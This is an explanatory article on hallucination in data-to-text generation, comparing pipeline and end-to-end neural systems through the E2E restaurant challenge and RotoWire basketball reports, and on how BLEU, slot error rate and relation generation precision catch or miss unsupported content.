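# Hallucination in end-to-end neural text generation and in pipeline systems

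## Two ways of turning data into text

Data-to-text generation is the automatic writing of prose from data such as a table of match statistics, a stream of sensor readings or a list of facts about a restaurant. It is part of natural language generation, which in its wider sense also includes translation and summarising, where the input is already text. Gatt and Krahmer (2017), in *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation*, list uses ranging from weather and financial reports to summaries of patient records. One of their examples is a *Los Angeles Times* report on a minor earthquake near Beverly Hills on 17 March 2014. The newspaper had the report out within three minutes because a program inserted the time, place and strength of the quake into a template.

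Such programs come in two broad designs. A pipeline divides the work into steps, and each step passes an explicit result to the next. The steps may be hand-written rules or neural networks. An end-to-end generator is one neural network that learns from examples to go from the input straight to the finished text, with no explicit result in between. Both designs can produce sentences that the input does not support, though they do so by different routes, and a very small input is enough to see how:

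`name[Cotto], eatType[coffee shop], near[The Bakers]`

The Cotto input comes from the E2E NLG (end-to-end natural language generation) Challenge, a competition of 2017 and 2018 in which research teams built generators for short restaurant descriptions. Each input is an unordered set of slots, and each slot is an attribute with its value. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2019) lists eight possible attributes: name, type of venue, price range, food, customer rating, area, a nearby landmark, and whether the place suits families. The Cotto input fills three of them and leaves the other five, including price range, blank.

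### Cotto through a pipeline

Reiter and Dale's *Building applied natural language generation systems* describes six basic tasks, which many pipelines carry out in roughly the same order.

Choosing the content comes first. In a hospital system this is a large job: a heart-rate monitor produces readings all day, and a report for the ward needs only the few moments when the rate dropped. For Cotto there is almost nothing to do. Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2018), in *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge*, point out that generation for dialogue systems involves no content selection, so everything in the input has to go into the text. The step hands on two statements about one place:

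`TYPE(Cotto, coffee shop)` and `NEAR(Cotto, The Bakers)`

The second step orders the statements. The input has no order, so the program needs a rule, for instance that the kind of place goes before its location. This puts TYPE first and NEAR second. The third step groups the statements into sentences. It can put both into one sentence, `[TYPE, NEAR]`, or give each its own, `[TYPE] [NEAR]`. Suppose it uses one sentence.

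The fourth step finds words. It turns the group into a template in which the verb is still in its dictionary form and the places are numbered gaps:

`ENTITY-1 be a coffee shop near ENTITY-2`

*Neural data-to-text generation* (Castro Ferreira, van der Lee and colleagues, 2019) uses templates of this kind in a pipeline whose steps are mostly neural networks. Tags mark the tense and number of each verb. Other words were possible here, such as "close to" or "café", and a system that aims at variety might pick among them at random.

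The fifth step decides how to refer to each entity. On first mention a name is the safe choice, which gives `Cotto be a coffee shop near The Bakers`. Had the third step chosen two sentences, this step could have used "it" for the second mention of Cotto. Grammatical realisation, the last step, turns "be" into "is", checks the article and adds the full stop:

"Cotto is a coffee shop near The Bakers."

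Gatt and Krahmer separate the early tasks, which concern the data and depend heavily on the application, from the late ones, which concern language and carry over more easily between applications. That reuse was one reason for building pipelines. Another, according to Castro Ferreira and colleagues, was that rules for turning input directly into finished text were too complex to write.

In this chain, a phrase about prices gets into the text only if a price slot triggers the rule that produces it. Dušek and colleagues observe that in the competition's template and rule systems, each template or rule relates to specific slots, and the program chooses it because those slots are in the input. This is a strong protection, but it is only as good as the rules. If the developer's phrase for every coffee shop were "a cheap coffee shop", the pipeline would invent a price for all of them, although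 the developer could at least find the line responsible. Pipelines also have their own weakness, which is that errors carry over to later steps. If the grouping step loses the NEAR statement, no later step can recover it.

### Cotto through an end-to-end generator

The network needs a sequence of symbols, so the developer first writes the input out as a string. Three of the competition systems, TGEN, Gong and Sheff2, also replaced the values of *name* and *near* with placeholders. Their networks therefore received something like `name X-name eatType coffee shop near X-near`, and a small program put the real names back afterwards. This helps with names that did not appear in the training data. It also means that these networks had to generate the words for the venue type and price range, but not names such as "Cotto" or "The Bakers".

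The network has two halves. The encoder reads the string and turns each symbol into a vector, a list of numbers that also reflects the symbols around it. The decoder then writes the text one word at a time. Before each word, it takes a weighted average of the encoder's vectors. The weights, called attention, let different parts of the input count more at different steps. The decoder combines this average with a record of the words so far to compute a probability for every word in the vocabulary.

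Suppose the decoder has produced "X-name is a". It might now give "coffee" a probability of 0.70, "pub" 0.15 and "place" 0.05, to invent some figures, and share the rest among thousands of other words. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive words gives the probability of the whole text *y* for the input *x*:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · p(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁, x)

Here *T* is the number of words, counting punctuation. Sharma, Gogineni and Ramakrishnan (2024), in *Neural Methods for Data-to-text Generation*, give this product as the quantity that training maximises, both for older recurrent networks, which read their input symbol by symbol, and for transformers, the design behind today's large language models. Each training example pairs an input with a reference text, which is a description that a person wrote for that input. The competition supplied 42,061 reference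 texts for 4,862 training inputs. An algorithm gradually adjusts the network's weights to increase the product over all the reference texts. In practice it uses the sum of the logarithms, which is easier to compute and reaches its maximum at the same weights.

The formula contains no term for slots. It only rewards the network for giving a high probability to the word the human writer used next. If the writer used "coffee", the loss is the same whether the network gave a probability of 0.15 to "pub" or to "café". A network can learn from this that `eatType coffee shop` usually goes with the words "coffee shop", and most of the time it does. But it also learns many other regularities, including which words tend to follow which, regardless of the input. Dušek and colleagues state that the plain version of the design therefore cannot control whether the text covers all the input slots. Attention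 does not provide this control, since nothing in ordinary training makes it cover each slot exactly once.

Choosing the most likely word at each step can produce a poor sentence, so the competition's neural systems mostly used beam search, which keeps several promising partial sentences (ten in TGEN) and extends them in parallel. TGEN and Gong, but not Sheff2, then passed the finished candidates to a reranker, a separate component that compares each candidate with the input and lowers its score for slots that do not match.

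This design is attractive because nobody has to write rules or mark which words in a reference text express which slot. Crowd workers can supply the pairs, and a new subject area needs new pairs instead of new code. There are also no separate steps, so errors can't pass from one step to the next.

### Three wrong sentences about Cotto

All three systems made errors on the Cotto input. TGEN, the organisers' baseline, produced "Cotto is a coffee shop with a low price range", followed by a correct second sentence about the location. Gong, a version of TGEN with further training, produced "Cotto is a place near The Bakers." Sheff2, a plain encoder-decoder network, produced "Cotto is a pub near The Bakers."

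TGEN's sentence contains an addition, because it states something absent from the input. Gong's contains an omission, because it leaves out the venue type and says only "place", which is vague but not wrong. Sheff2's contains a wrong value, because it gives the venue type incorrectly. Replacing the coffee shop with a pub could also be described as an omission plus an addition, but the same mistake would then count twice. Dušek and colleagues count a wrong value as one error when they compute the slot error rate, which is roughly the number of additions, omissions and wrong values per input slot. In the rest of this account, "unsupported content" means additions and wrong values. It excludes omissions, because they leave out information without stating anything the input doesn't support.

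These three outputs were chosen because they contain errors, and the input was not especially hard. Dušek and colleagues print two more outputs for it. A system with templates drawn from the training texts got everything right, and so did another neural system apart from a missing full stop. One crowd worker, who could see the input, scored all five for overall quality: 100 and 97 for the two correct sentences, 85 for TGEN's, 85 for Gong's, and 82 for the one that called the coffee shop a pub. That sentence scored only three points below one that left the venue type vague, though a single rater's scores are weak evidence and the organisers used only the order of such scores.

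Ehud Reiter, who co-wrote the article on the six tasks, discussed the same three outputs on his blog after the 2018 conference on natural language generation and ranked them much further apart. He regards omitting important information as very undesirable, and inventing or misstating it as completely unacceptable in texts that carry medical, financial or engineering information. He would extend this to many consumer uses, because someone who goes to Cotto expecting low prices and finds it expensive has a fair complaint.

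Reiter uses "hallucination" to describe saying things "that are not true, or at least are not in the input data". This combines two different tests, faithfulness (agreement with the input) and factuality (agreement with the world). TGEN's low price range is unfaithful because the input doesn't mention prices, but it may well be factual, since many coffee shops are cheap. Conversely, if Cotto had become a pub last year and nobody had updated the database, "Cotto is a coffee shop" would be faithful but false, and Sheff2's sentence would be true by luck.

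Faithfulness is the more practical test for a data-to-text system, because the system has only the input to work from and a checker can compare the text with that input without looking up facts about the restaurant. But reasonable people will disagree about some cases, such as whether "Cotto serves coffee" goes beyond `eatType[coffee shop]`, because they allow different amounts of ordinary inference.

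### What BLEU measures

For years the usual way to score generators automatically was BLEU, a measure from machine translation that compares the output with one or more reference texts. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, it calculates the share of the output's sequences that also occur in a reference, counting each sequence at most as often as a reference contains it. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, lowered by a penalty if the output is shorter than the reference, and ranges from 0 to 1.

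Reiter asks what BLEU would do with a reference text that reads "Cotto is a coffee shop near The Bakers." He suspects that it would probably prefer Sheff2's false sentence to a correct but slightly clumsy paraphrase. One can work this out by hand, counting the full stop as a word:

| | "Cotto is a pub near The Bakers." | "Cotto is a coffee shop. It is located near The Bakers." |
|---|---|---|
| Single words found in the reference | 7 of 8 | 9 of 13 |
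| Two-word sequences | 5 of 7 | 7 of 12 |
| Three-word sequences | 3 of 6 | 5 of 11 |
| Four-word sequences | 1 of 5 | 3 of 10 |
| Geometric mean | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| After the length penalty | 0.44 | 0.48 |

The false sentence has the larger overlap for sequences of one, two and three words, and a higher mean across all four sequence lengths. It scores lower only because it has eight words to the reference's nine, which incurs a penalty factor of about 0.88. So Reiter's guess is right about the overlap and narrowly wrong about the final score, at least for this sentence on its own. Evaluations normally compute the penalty once, from the total length of all outputs in the test set, so a single short sentence can easily go unpenalized.

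The correct sentence "Cotto is a café near The Bakers" scores 0.44, the same as the pub sentence, because one word fails to match in each and BLEU cannot distinguish a synonym from a falsehood. "Near The Bakers you will find a coffee shop called Cotto" is also correct, but it has no four-word sequence in common with the reference. One of the four shares is therefore zero, which makes the geometric mean zero, and with it the sentence's score in BLEU's basic form.

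More reference texts help somewhat, since one of them may use the same wording as the paraphrase, and the competition's data had about eight per input. But BLEU still compares the output only with the reference texts, not with the input. Reiter warns that a team that relies mainly on BLEU can therefore get a respectable score without noticing that its system describes coffee shops as pubs.

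## The first end-to-end neural generators and their slot errors, 2015 to 2016

Researchers began to replace hand-written generators with neural networks for reasons other than accuracy. In *Stochastic Language Generation in Dialogue using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wen, Gašić and colleagues (2015) compared their network with a hand-written generator for a telephone-style restaurant guide to San Francisco. The hand-written generator, which its developers had tuned over a long period, made no slot errors on 1,039 test inputs with 1,848 slots.

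One complaint was that someone had to write the rules, then rewrite them for a new domain, such as hotels, or for another language. In a second paper from the same year, *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Wen, Gašić and colleagues (2015) add that a program that keeps repeating the same stilted sentences is tedious to talk to.

Earlier statistical generators reduced rule-writing but required annotated data. BAGEL, a system from 2010, learned from sentences in which annotators had marked the phrase that expresses each input item, for instance "near the river" for `area=riverside`. This marking, called alignment, is slow and expensive, and the neural generators did not need it. For the restaurant guide, all the training and test material came from crowd workers, who typed 5,193 system responses to about a thousand sampled dialogues.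 *Multi-domain Neural Network Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016) describes the approach as learning "end-to-end without a modular pipeline".

### Fixed phrases and open vocabularies

Because each phrase in a hand-written pipeline hangs on an input item, a developer with some patience could print every sentence that the program can produce for the Cotto input. A neural decoder has no such list. At each step its last layer computes a score *z* for every word in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

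p(word j) = exp(z_j) / Σ_i exp(z_i)

Peters, Niculae and Martins point out in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) that softmax never gives a word a probability of exactly zero. This is because softmax exponentiates each word's score, and the exponential of any number is greater than zero. Every word therefore remains possible, however the input changes the scores.

Dušek and Jurčíček (2016), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Generation for Spoken Dialogue via Deep Syntax Trees and Strings*, trained TGEN, which later became the baseline of the restaurant competition. Its output vocabulary had about 170 words, and its sentences averaged about 13 words. Even with this small vocabulary, there are 170¹³, or roughly 10²⁹, strings of that length, and the network assigns each of them some probability for every input.

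This argument explains why an unsupported word is possible, but how often one appears depends on what the network has learned. Nearly all of those strings are gibberish, with probabilities so small that no search would return them, and a network could in principle give "pub" such a low probability after a coffee-shop input that the error never appeared.

Nor does the openness belong to neural networks as such. Peters and colleagues replaced softmax with functions that set low-scoring words to exactly zero. When one of their models had to form the past participle of "draw", only three outputs kept any probability. Unfortunately "drawed" had 66.4 per cent and "drawn" 32.2. A short list can still have the wrong answer at the top, because the cut-off depends on the scores and not on any check against the input. (Their experiments covered word inflection and translation, not data-to-text generation.)

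Pipelines are also less safe than the argument may suggest. A false phrase such as "a cheap coffee shop" can get into a pipeline without a developer writing it. FORGE3, a template system in the restaurant competition, took its templates from the crowd workers' texts, and it covered its inputs less accurately than the average entry. Dušek and colleagues suspect that the templates copied errors from those texts. If a developer makes one step of a pipeline neural, that step has the same softmax and open vocabulary as an end-to-end generator. Its explicit output may be easier to inspect, but it can already contain the mistake.

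### The SC-LSTM

The early neural generators had mechanisms to control which slots they expressed. In the first Cambridge system, the network received the input again at every word, as a vector with a 1 for each slot value to express and a 0 for everything else. But a vector that never changes doesn't show which slots the sentence has already covered, and networks that use one tend to repeat some slots and omit others. Wen and colleagues therefore reduced a slot's entry by a fixed factor at each step after its placeholder had appeared in the sentence.

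This only works for slots that have a placeholder, such as a restaurant's name. `kids_allowed=no` might be expressed as "does not allow children" or in several other ways, so there is no single value to swap for a placeholder. The same is true when a customer doesn't care about the price range.

The semantically conditioned LSTM, or SC-LSTM, learns when to cross off a slot. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with a memory cell that carries information from word to word. Wen and colleagues added a second cell holding the slot vector *d*, and a "reading gate" *r* that updates it at each step:

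r_t = σ(W_wr w_t + α W_hr h_t₋₁)

d_t = r_t ⊙ d_t₋₁

Here *w_t* is the current word, *h_t₋₁* is the network's state after the previous step, the *W*s are learned weights and α is a constant, which they set to 0.5. The function σ squeezes every result into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Suppose the current word is the placeholder for the venue type. A well-trained gate then produces a value near 0 for that slot and values near 1 for the others, so the venue type fades from the vector and the rest stays. What remains feeds into the memory cell *c*, and through it into the choice of the next word:

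c_t = f_t ⊙ c_t₋₁ + i_t ⊙ ĉ_t + tanh(W_dc d_t)

The first two terms come from an ordinary LSTM, which keeps part of its old memory and adds part of a proposed new memory. The third term adds the contribution of the slots still to be expressed.

Training needed two additions to the usual loss:

F = cross-entropy + ‖d_T‖ + Σ_t η ξ^‖d_t₊₁ − d_t‖

Cross-entropy is the standard penalty for giving the human writer's next word a low probability. The second term is the size of the slot vector after the last word *T*, so the loss rises if any slot has not been crossed off when the sentence ends. The third term raises the loss sharply when the gate crosses off several slots at once. With η = 0.0001 and ξ = 100, a change of size 1 in the vector adds 0.01 to the loss, while a change of size 2 adds 1.

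These mechanisms mainly target omissions and repetitions. Because the gate only multiplies, a slot that starts at 0 stays at 0, so the vector never encodes a price range that the input lacks. But the softmax can still produce words that mention a price, and neither of the extra terms penalises this.

Some protection against that came afterwards, from a filter. The network generated 20 candidate sentences for each input by random sampling. A reranker then scored them by the losses of two networks, one of which read the sentence backwards, and by a heavily weighted slot error rate:

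ERR = (p + q) / N

*N* is the number of slots in the input, *p* the number of missing slots and *q* the number of redundant ones. The program finds the missing and redundant slots by matching placeholders. This is the original form of the measure. The first Cambridge paper had used the plain count *p* + *q*, which it traces to a generator from 2000.

Wen and colleagues averaged the slot error rate over the best five of the 20 candidates. An LSTM without a gate had an error rate of 1.79 per cent for restaurants and 1.93 per cent for hotels. The hand-set gate reduced these rates to 0.63 and 1.53, the learned gate to 0.62 and 0.78, and a two-layer version of the learned gate to 0.46 and 0.41. The hand-written generator again had a rate of 0.0 in both domains, but its BLEU score for restaurants was 0.451, compared with 0.731 for the two-layer network.

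These rates are low, but the measure behind them was also used to filter the candidates. In the first Cambridge paper's comparison of single best candidates, the network made no slot errors, as expected when the program chooses from 20 sentences and discards those that fail the same test. The measure also could not check yes-or-no slots or "don't care" values, the cases that had motivated the learned gate. Human judges could have noticed errors in those. They scored the SC-LSTM at 2.59 out of 3 for informativeness and the two-layer version at 2.58, against 2.53 for a simpler recurrent network with the hand-set gate. The two-layer version's lead over that network was not statistically significant. Informativeness meant whether the sentence contained everything in the input, and nobody asked the judges whether it contained anything else.

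### TGEN and its reranker

Dušek and Jurčíček relied more on selecting among the generator's outputs and did not modify the generator itself. Their system, TGEN, was an encoder-decoder network with attention, trained on only 202 inputs from the BAGEL restaurant data, with two sentences for each input and without the alignments.

Beam search produced the candidates, and a second network, the classifier, predicted whether each candidate expressed each slot value that occurred in the training data. These predictions form a string of ones and zeros, and the slot values in the input form another. The number of positions in which the two strings differ, the Hamming distance, is the number of apparent errors. For Cotto, a sentence that adds a low price range or leaves out the coffee shop differs from the input in one position. A sentence that calls the place a pub differs in two, because "coffee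 shop" is 0 and "pub" is 1.

The program subtracted 100 times the distance from the candidate's log probability. A sentence with one more apparent error would have to be more than e¹⁰⁰ times as probable to rank higher, so in practice the classifier's output determined the ranking, and the generator's probabilities mattered only among candidates with the same distance.

TGEN could also work in two steps. In that mode the network generated a syntax tree, with dictionary forms of the words, and a separate program turned the tree into a sentence. This makes the paper an early comparison of a pipeline with a one-step generator using the same kind of network. Dušek and Jurčíček counted incorrect, missing and repeated information by hand in 42 outputs per version:

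| Selection method | Straight to words | Through a syntax tree |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely word at each step | 37 | 20 |
| Beam search with 100 candidates | 32 | 28 |
| Reranker, 5 candidates | 27 | 24 |
| Reranker, 10 candidates | 21 | 25 |
| Reranker, 100 candidates | 19 | 19 |

Without selection, the one-step version made nearly one error per sentence. Most errors were wrong values that replaced similar ones, such as Italian for French food or the riverside for the city centre, and the network tended to produce whichever value was more frequent in the training data. For one French restaurant by the river, it wrote "serves italian food" both with and without beam search, and the top-ranked sentence included "french" only after reranking.

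The two-step version, which used an intermediate tree, had about half as many counted errors as the one-step version, but the difference disappeared once the reranker had 100 candidates. Part of the gap came from the counting, since a confusion between two similar items counted as two errors and the one-step version made more of these confusions. The program that turned trees into sentences worked almost flawlessly, so the two-step version's remaining errors came mostly from its neural step. With 42 sentences per version, small differences in the table mean little, but the result is consistent with the point that a pipeline with a neural step inherits that step's open vocabulary.

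The same paper lists zero errors for the original BAGEL system, which had used the alignments. Dušek and Jurčíček inferred this figure from the system's architecture, not from a count of errors.

### Slot error rate

Counting placeholders can detect slot errors if nearly every value has one. TGEN, Gong and Sheff2 had placeholders only for *name* and *near*, so a checker also has to match phrases such as "by the river" to values such as `area=riverside`.

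Reed, Oraby and Walker (2018), in *Can Neural Generators for Dialogue Learn Sentence Planning and Discourse Structuring?*, wrote text patterns for the purpose. A script searches the finished sentence for phrases that express each attribute and value, compares what it finds with the input, and computes

SER = (S + D + I + H) / N

*S* stands for substitutions (wrong values), *D* for deletions (omissions), *I* for insertions and *H* for hallucinations. *Learning from Mistakes* (2020) uses "hallucination" only for an attribute that was absent from the input, so calling a coffee shop a pub would be a substitution. Dušek and colleagues adopted the formula for the competition and counted missed slots, added slots, wrong values and repetitions.

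The form of the measure matters for the three faulty sentences about Cotto, whose input has three slots:

| How the checker finds errors | TGEN: adds a low price range | Gong: leaves out the venue type | Sheff2: "pub" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholders, if every value had one | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Placeholders for *name* and *near* only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patterns, including wrong values | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

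In the top row, "pub" and "coffee shop" would both turn into the placeholder for the venue type, and the sentence would appear to have no errors. A generator that used such a placeholder could not have written "pub", though, because the program would have filled it with the value from the input. The middle row shows what the original formula would give for these systems as they were, and it misses all three errors.

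With patterns, each sentence scores 33 per cent, so the measure catches every error but counts an invented price the same as a vague "place". The score for a whole test set is the total number of errors divided by the total number of slots. This is not strictly the percentage of slots that are wrong, because a text can add more slots than the input contains.

The patterns are imperfect. For *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019) checked their script by hand and found mistakes in 39 of 200 human-written texts, but in only 2 of 400 system outputs. Neural generators stick to common phrasing, which is easier to match. A harder problem is that the script covers only the eight attributes of the restaurant data. If a generator wrote that Cotto has live music, no pattern would match and the slot error rate would stay at zero. Newer checkers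 can in principle flag such a claim. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), for example, uses a language model prompt that includes a label for facts that cannot be checked against the data.

Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser also tested both early remedies on the competition's much larger and noisier data, using a slot error rate that excluded repetitions. TGEN's rate was 15.94 per cent without its reranker and 4.27 per cent with it. Replacing the reranker's classifier with the matching script lowered the rate to 1.80 per cent. The classifier was therefore responsible for more than half of the errors left after reranking. The rest presumably remained because the beam contained no sentence that the script counted as correct.

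The SC-LSTM did badly, with an error rate of 31.51 per cent, mostly from omissions and wrong values. Dušek and colleagues attribute this mainly to placeholders, which the system relied on more heavily than TGEN did. If they are right, its low error rates on the San Francisco data depended a good deal on how its developers prepared the data. The two sets of figures come from different versions of the measure, but that can hardly explain a gap this large.

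### Following the slots through attention

Patterns can also select candidates well, but somebody has to write them for each new subject, which brings back some of the labour that neural generators were supposed to remove. Juraska and Walker (2021), in *Attention Is Indeed All You Need*, spent dozens of hours on their own pattern-based checker, then looked for a substitute inside the generator.

Their method, SEA-GUIDE, works with T5 and BART, two networks that had already learned from large amounts of general text before Juraska and Walker trained them on data-to-text pairs. It reads the attention weights between the output and the input while the decoder is writing, and keeps a record of the slots that the sentence seems to have mentioned:

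- Just after the decoder copies a word from the input, the lowest layer puts a very high weight on that word. A weight above 0.9 counts as a certain mention.
- Just before a paraphrase, the weight rises on the input word behind it. In one example, attention went to "poor" as the decoder was about to write "distasteful". An average above 0.4 over the lower half of the layers (0.3 in BART) counts as a probable mention.
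- When the end of the sentence is the most likely next symbol, a weight above 0.1 on a slot suggests that the slot is still missing. The program then deletes a probable mention from the record, but not a certain one.

The last check is necessary because attention also rises on slots that would have fitted at some point in the sentence but do not appear in it. After beam search, SEA-GUIDE picks the candidate with the fewest apparent errors. It needs no extra training or domain-specific rules.

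On the restaurant data, the small version of T5 had a slot error rate of 2.85 per cent with ordinary beam search and 0.04 per cent with SEA-GUIDE, close to the 0.02 per cent with the hand-written checker as a reranker. On a set of video game descriptions, the rate fell from 0.95 per cent to 0.49 with SEA-GUIDE and 0.24 with the checker. The same checker was used to measure these error rates, which gave it an advantage as a reranker, although two annotators confirmed at least 94 per cent of the errors it reported on each of three datasets.

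Yes-or-no slots remained difficult, as they had been in 2015. For a game that did have a Linux version, T5 generated "not available on Steam, Linux, or Mac", and SEA-GUIDE did not detect the error. Additions are a more basic problem. An invented price range has no counterpart in the input, so attention weights over the input words cannot reveal it, and Juraska and Walker place arbitrary hallucinations outside the method's scope. Their slot error rate counts missed, incorrect and repeated slots, with no separate category for added ones. By that definition, TGEN's sentence about Cotto and its low price range would apparently score zero.

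## Basketball reports: neural models against a template, 2017

In *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017) tested neural generators on reports of NBA basketball games. This task is harder than describing restaurants, where the text is short and has to mention everything in the input. The game reports run to several hundred words, and the input contains far more than fits into them. They compared several neural models with a template program that describes every game in eight sentences.

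### The RotoWire data

The reports come from rotowire.com, where professional writers cover the NBA for fans of fantasy basketball, a game in which imaginary teams score points from the statistics of real games. The collection has 4,853 reports on games between January 2014 and March 2017, averaging 337 words each. Each report comes with two tables, a box score for the players and a line score for the teams. Wiseman and colleagues treat every cell as a record with an entity, a type and a value, such as (Russell Westbrook, points, 50). There are 39 types, and a game has 628 records on average. A report mentions only a few dozen of them, so the generator also has to select which records to include.

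Wiseman and colleagues wanted texts that mainly convey what is in the tables, because one can check such texts against the tables. They also collected 10,903 reports by fans from SB Nation, but every model did badly on those, presumably because many fans wrote about other things. RotoWire has a milder form of the same problem. Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding*, found that about 40 per cent of the content of its reports has no direct counterpart in the tables. The writers mention winning streaks, turning points in the game and the next opponents. For this reason, *Map&Make* (2025), which uses the data in reverse to turn reports into tables, covers only statistics from the match itself.

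### Models that copy

The basic model is an encoder-decoder network with attention, like TGEN, except that it encodes each record separately. In such a network "28" is a word like any other, and the decoder has to generate it from the vocabulary. Wiseman and colleagues therefore let the decoder copy a value from a record instead. In the more accurate of their two versions, conditional copy, the network first computes how likely it is that the next word is a copy, then mixes two distributions:

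p(word) = p(copy) · p_copy(word) + (1 − p(copy)) · p_gen(word)

Here p_gen is the usual softmax over the vocabulary, while p_copy covers only the values in the tables and sums the weights of all records with the same value. As an invented example, suppose the text so far is "Klay Thompson scored" and the probability of copying is 0.9. The records with the value 28 have a combined weight of 0.6, those with 23 have 0.3, and the vocabulary softmax gives each number 0.05. Then "28" gets 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.545, and "23" gets 0.275. In the joint copy version, one softmax covers both records and vocabulary, so a higher score for a word that no record contains lowers the probability of every record.

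A copied number comes from the tables, but the 628 records contain almost any small number, and nothing forces the network to copy from the right player's row.

Some of the joint-copy models had an additional training loss term, called reconstruction. It requires the network to predict records of the game from the decoder's internal states over stretches of up to 100 words, so the loss rises if those states retain too little information about the records. The network makes three predictions for each stretch, and one variant also penalises differences among them.

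### The template

The template program writes an opening sentence with the result, one sentence for each of the six highest scorers, and a closing sentence. *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning* (Puduppully, Dong and Lapata, 2018) includes the template's report on the Golden State Warriors' win over the Boston Celtics. The opening gives the teams, their win–loss records (10–2 and 6–6) and the score, 104–88. The next sentence gives Klay Thompson's 28 points, shooting figures and 4 rebounds, and five more sentences follow in exactly the same form.

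The template program is much cruder than the six-step pipeline for Cotto. It has no step for determining which players mattered, and it never merges sentences or uses pronouns. It is a good test of how accurate a program can be without learning, but not of how well a carefully built pipeline can write.

### Relation generation precision

To compare the systems, Wiseman and colleagues devised a measure that checks the text against the tables. It uses an extractor, a set of neural networks that turn sentences back into records.

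The extractor's training data came from the human-written reports. Each name of a player, team or city was paired with each number in the same sentence. If the tables had a record with that name and number, the pair was labeled with the record's type, and otherwise it was labeled "none". Some pairs fit two types, such as when a player had five rebounds and five assists, and the training accepted either. Six networks learned to predict the label from the words of the sentence and their distance from the name and the number.

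To score a generated report, the extractor predicts a type for every name-number pair and discards the pairs with the label "none". The rest form a set *E* of extracted facts, in which repeated facts count once. If *R* is the set of records for the game, then

precision = |E ∩ R| / |E|

One neural report on the Warriors game credits Thompson with "a 28-point, 10-rebound double-double". If the extractor works correctly, it extracts (Thompson, 28, points) and (Thompson, 10, rebounds). Only the first matches the tables, because Thompson had 4 rebounds, so the precision for this phrase is one half. Kevin Durant had 10 rebounds, so the number was in the input, but in another player's row.

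Wiseman and colleagues obtained these results on the 728 test reports, with BLEU multiplied by 100:

| | Precision (%) | Correct facts per report | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 99.3 | 49.6 | 6.78 |
| Joint copy with reconstruction | 61.2 | 11.0 | 10.88 |
| The same with the penalty on differences | 60.3 | 9.2 | 12.96 |
| Conditional copy | 71.8 | 12.8 | 14.49 |

The template program copies its numbers straight from the tables, so the 0.7 per cent of its facts scored as wrong are probably mistakes by the extractor. The conditional copy model produced 12.8 correct facts per report at a precision of 71.8 per cent, which implies about five wrong ones per report. It had more than ten times as many wrong facts as the template, but its BLEU score was more than twice as high.

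The human-written reports scored only 91.8 per cent on the development data. The extractor misreads some sentences, and some numbers in the reports refer to other games, so a generator that writes like the journalists is unlikely to score 100 per cent.

Crowd workers checked 20 generated sentences from each of 20 games against the tables. The average conditional-copy sentence had 3.05 facts that the tables supported and 1.48 that they contradicted. Plain joint copy averaged more contradicted facts (2.31) than supported ones (1.65). Human-written sentences averaged 2.04 supported facts and 0.70 contradicted ones. The study did not include the template.

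For professional sportswriters, 0.70 contradicted facts per sentence is a lot, and errors in the tables may explain part of it. According to the notes for harvardnlp's *boxscore-data*, the public release of the data, some line scores had the two team names swapped until January 2018. An accurate report on such a game contradicts its table, and a network trained on that report and table learns from a false example. But these errors were not the main reason for the neural models' mistakes, because the best model's precision on the corrected data was still only 75.6 per cent.

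Wiseman and colleagues also print a conditional-copy report on a game between the Utah Jazz and the Houston Rockets. It opens with a Jazz victory in Salt Lake City. A few sentences later, it says the Rockets out-rebounded the Rockets 49 to 49, which gave them the victory "in front of their home crowd". Wiseman and colleagues call this last phrase hallucinated, say that nothing in the tables supports it, and suggest that the network produced it because such words are likely in a basketball report. But the network received a home-or-away marker with the records, so the phrase is arguably closer to a wrong value than to an addition. The precision score is the same either way, because the phrase contains no number for the extractor to pair with a name.

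### Facts outside the measure

The extractor found only about 60 per cent of the table-supported facts in human-written reports. If the neural models were more accurate in the facts it missed, the template's measured lead would be too large. Puduppully and colleagues later found that the scoring code ignored numbers written as words, as in "seven rebounds". After they fixed the bug and retrained the extractor, it found about 80 per cent of the supported facts. For the best model of 2017, the count of correct facts rose from 16.8 to 23.7 per report, while precision went from 75.6 to 74.8 per cent. The newly detected facts were therefore wrong about as often as the others, so the extractor's poor recall does not explain the model's low precision.

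Another flaw, if anything, favoured the neural models. Thomson, Reiter and Sripada (2020) point out in *SportSett:Basketball* that some games have reports by more than one writer, and that the random split put some of these games in both the training and the test data. When they removed the overlap and retrained a later neural system, they found no significant change in its BLEU scores, but they did not test its precision.

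A more serious limitation is that the extractor can only represent a relation between a name and a number in the same sentence, and only if that relation is one of the 39 types. It cannot represent the arena, the day of the week or the next opponent. Wang points out that invented facts of this sort do not lower a system's precision and can raise its BLEU score, because the human writers mention similar things.

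The template benefits from this too. In its closing sentence, the winners' "next game will be at home against the Dallas Mavericks" and the losers "will travel to play the Bulls". Wiseman and colleagues included this sentence because RotoWire's writers often finish with the next fixtures. But the tables contain no fixtures, and the program names the same two opponents after every game, even if the Mavericks themselves won it. In the two template reports that Puduppully and colleagues print, the Warriors and the Washington Wizards both have Dallas as their next visitors.

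So every report by a system with 99.3 per cent precision contains unsupported content. Researchers have treated the closing sentence about the next game differently. Puduppully and colleagues mark the template's reports as entirely correct, including the ending, and *Data-to-text Generation with Macro Planning* (2021) describes the template as "always faithful to the input". Wang, who was preparing a version of the data without such content, calls the ending ungrounded and removes it. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, call a next-game sentence without data "pure hallucination", although their annotators would not mark it as an error if it was true.

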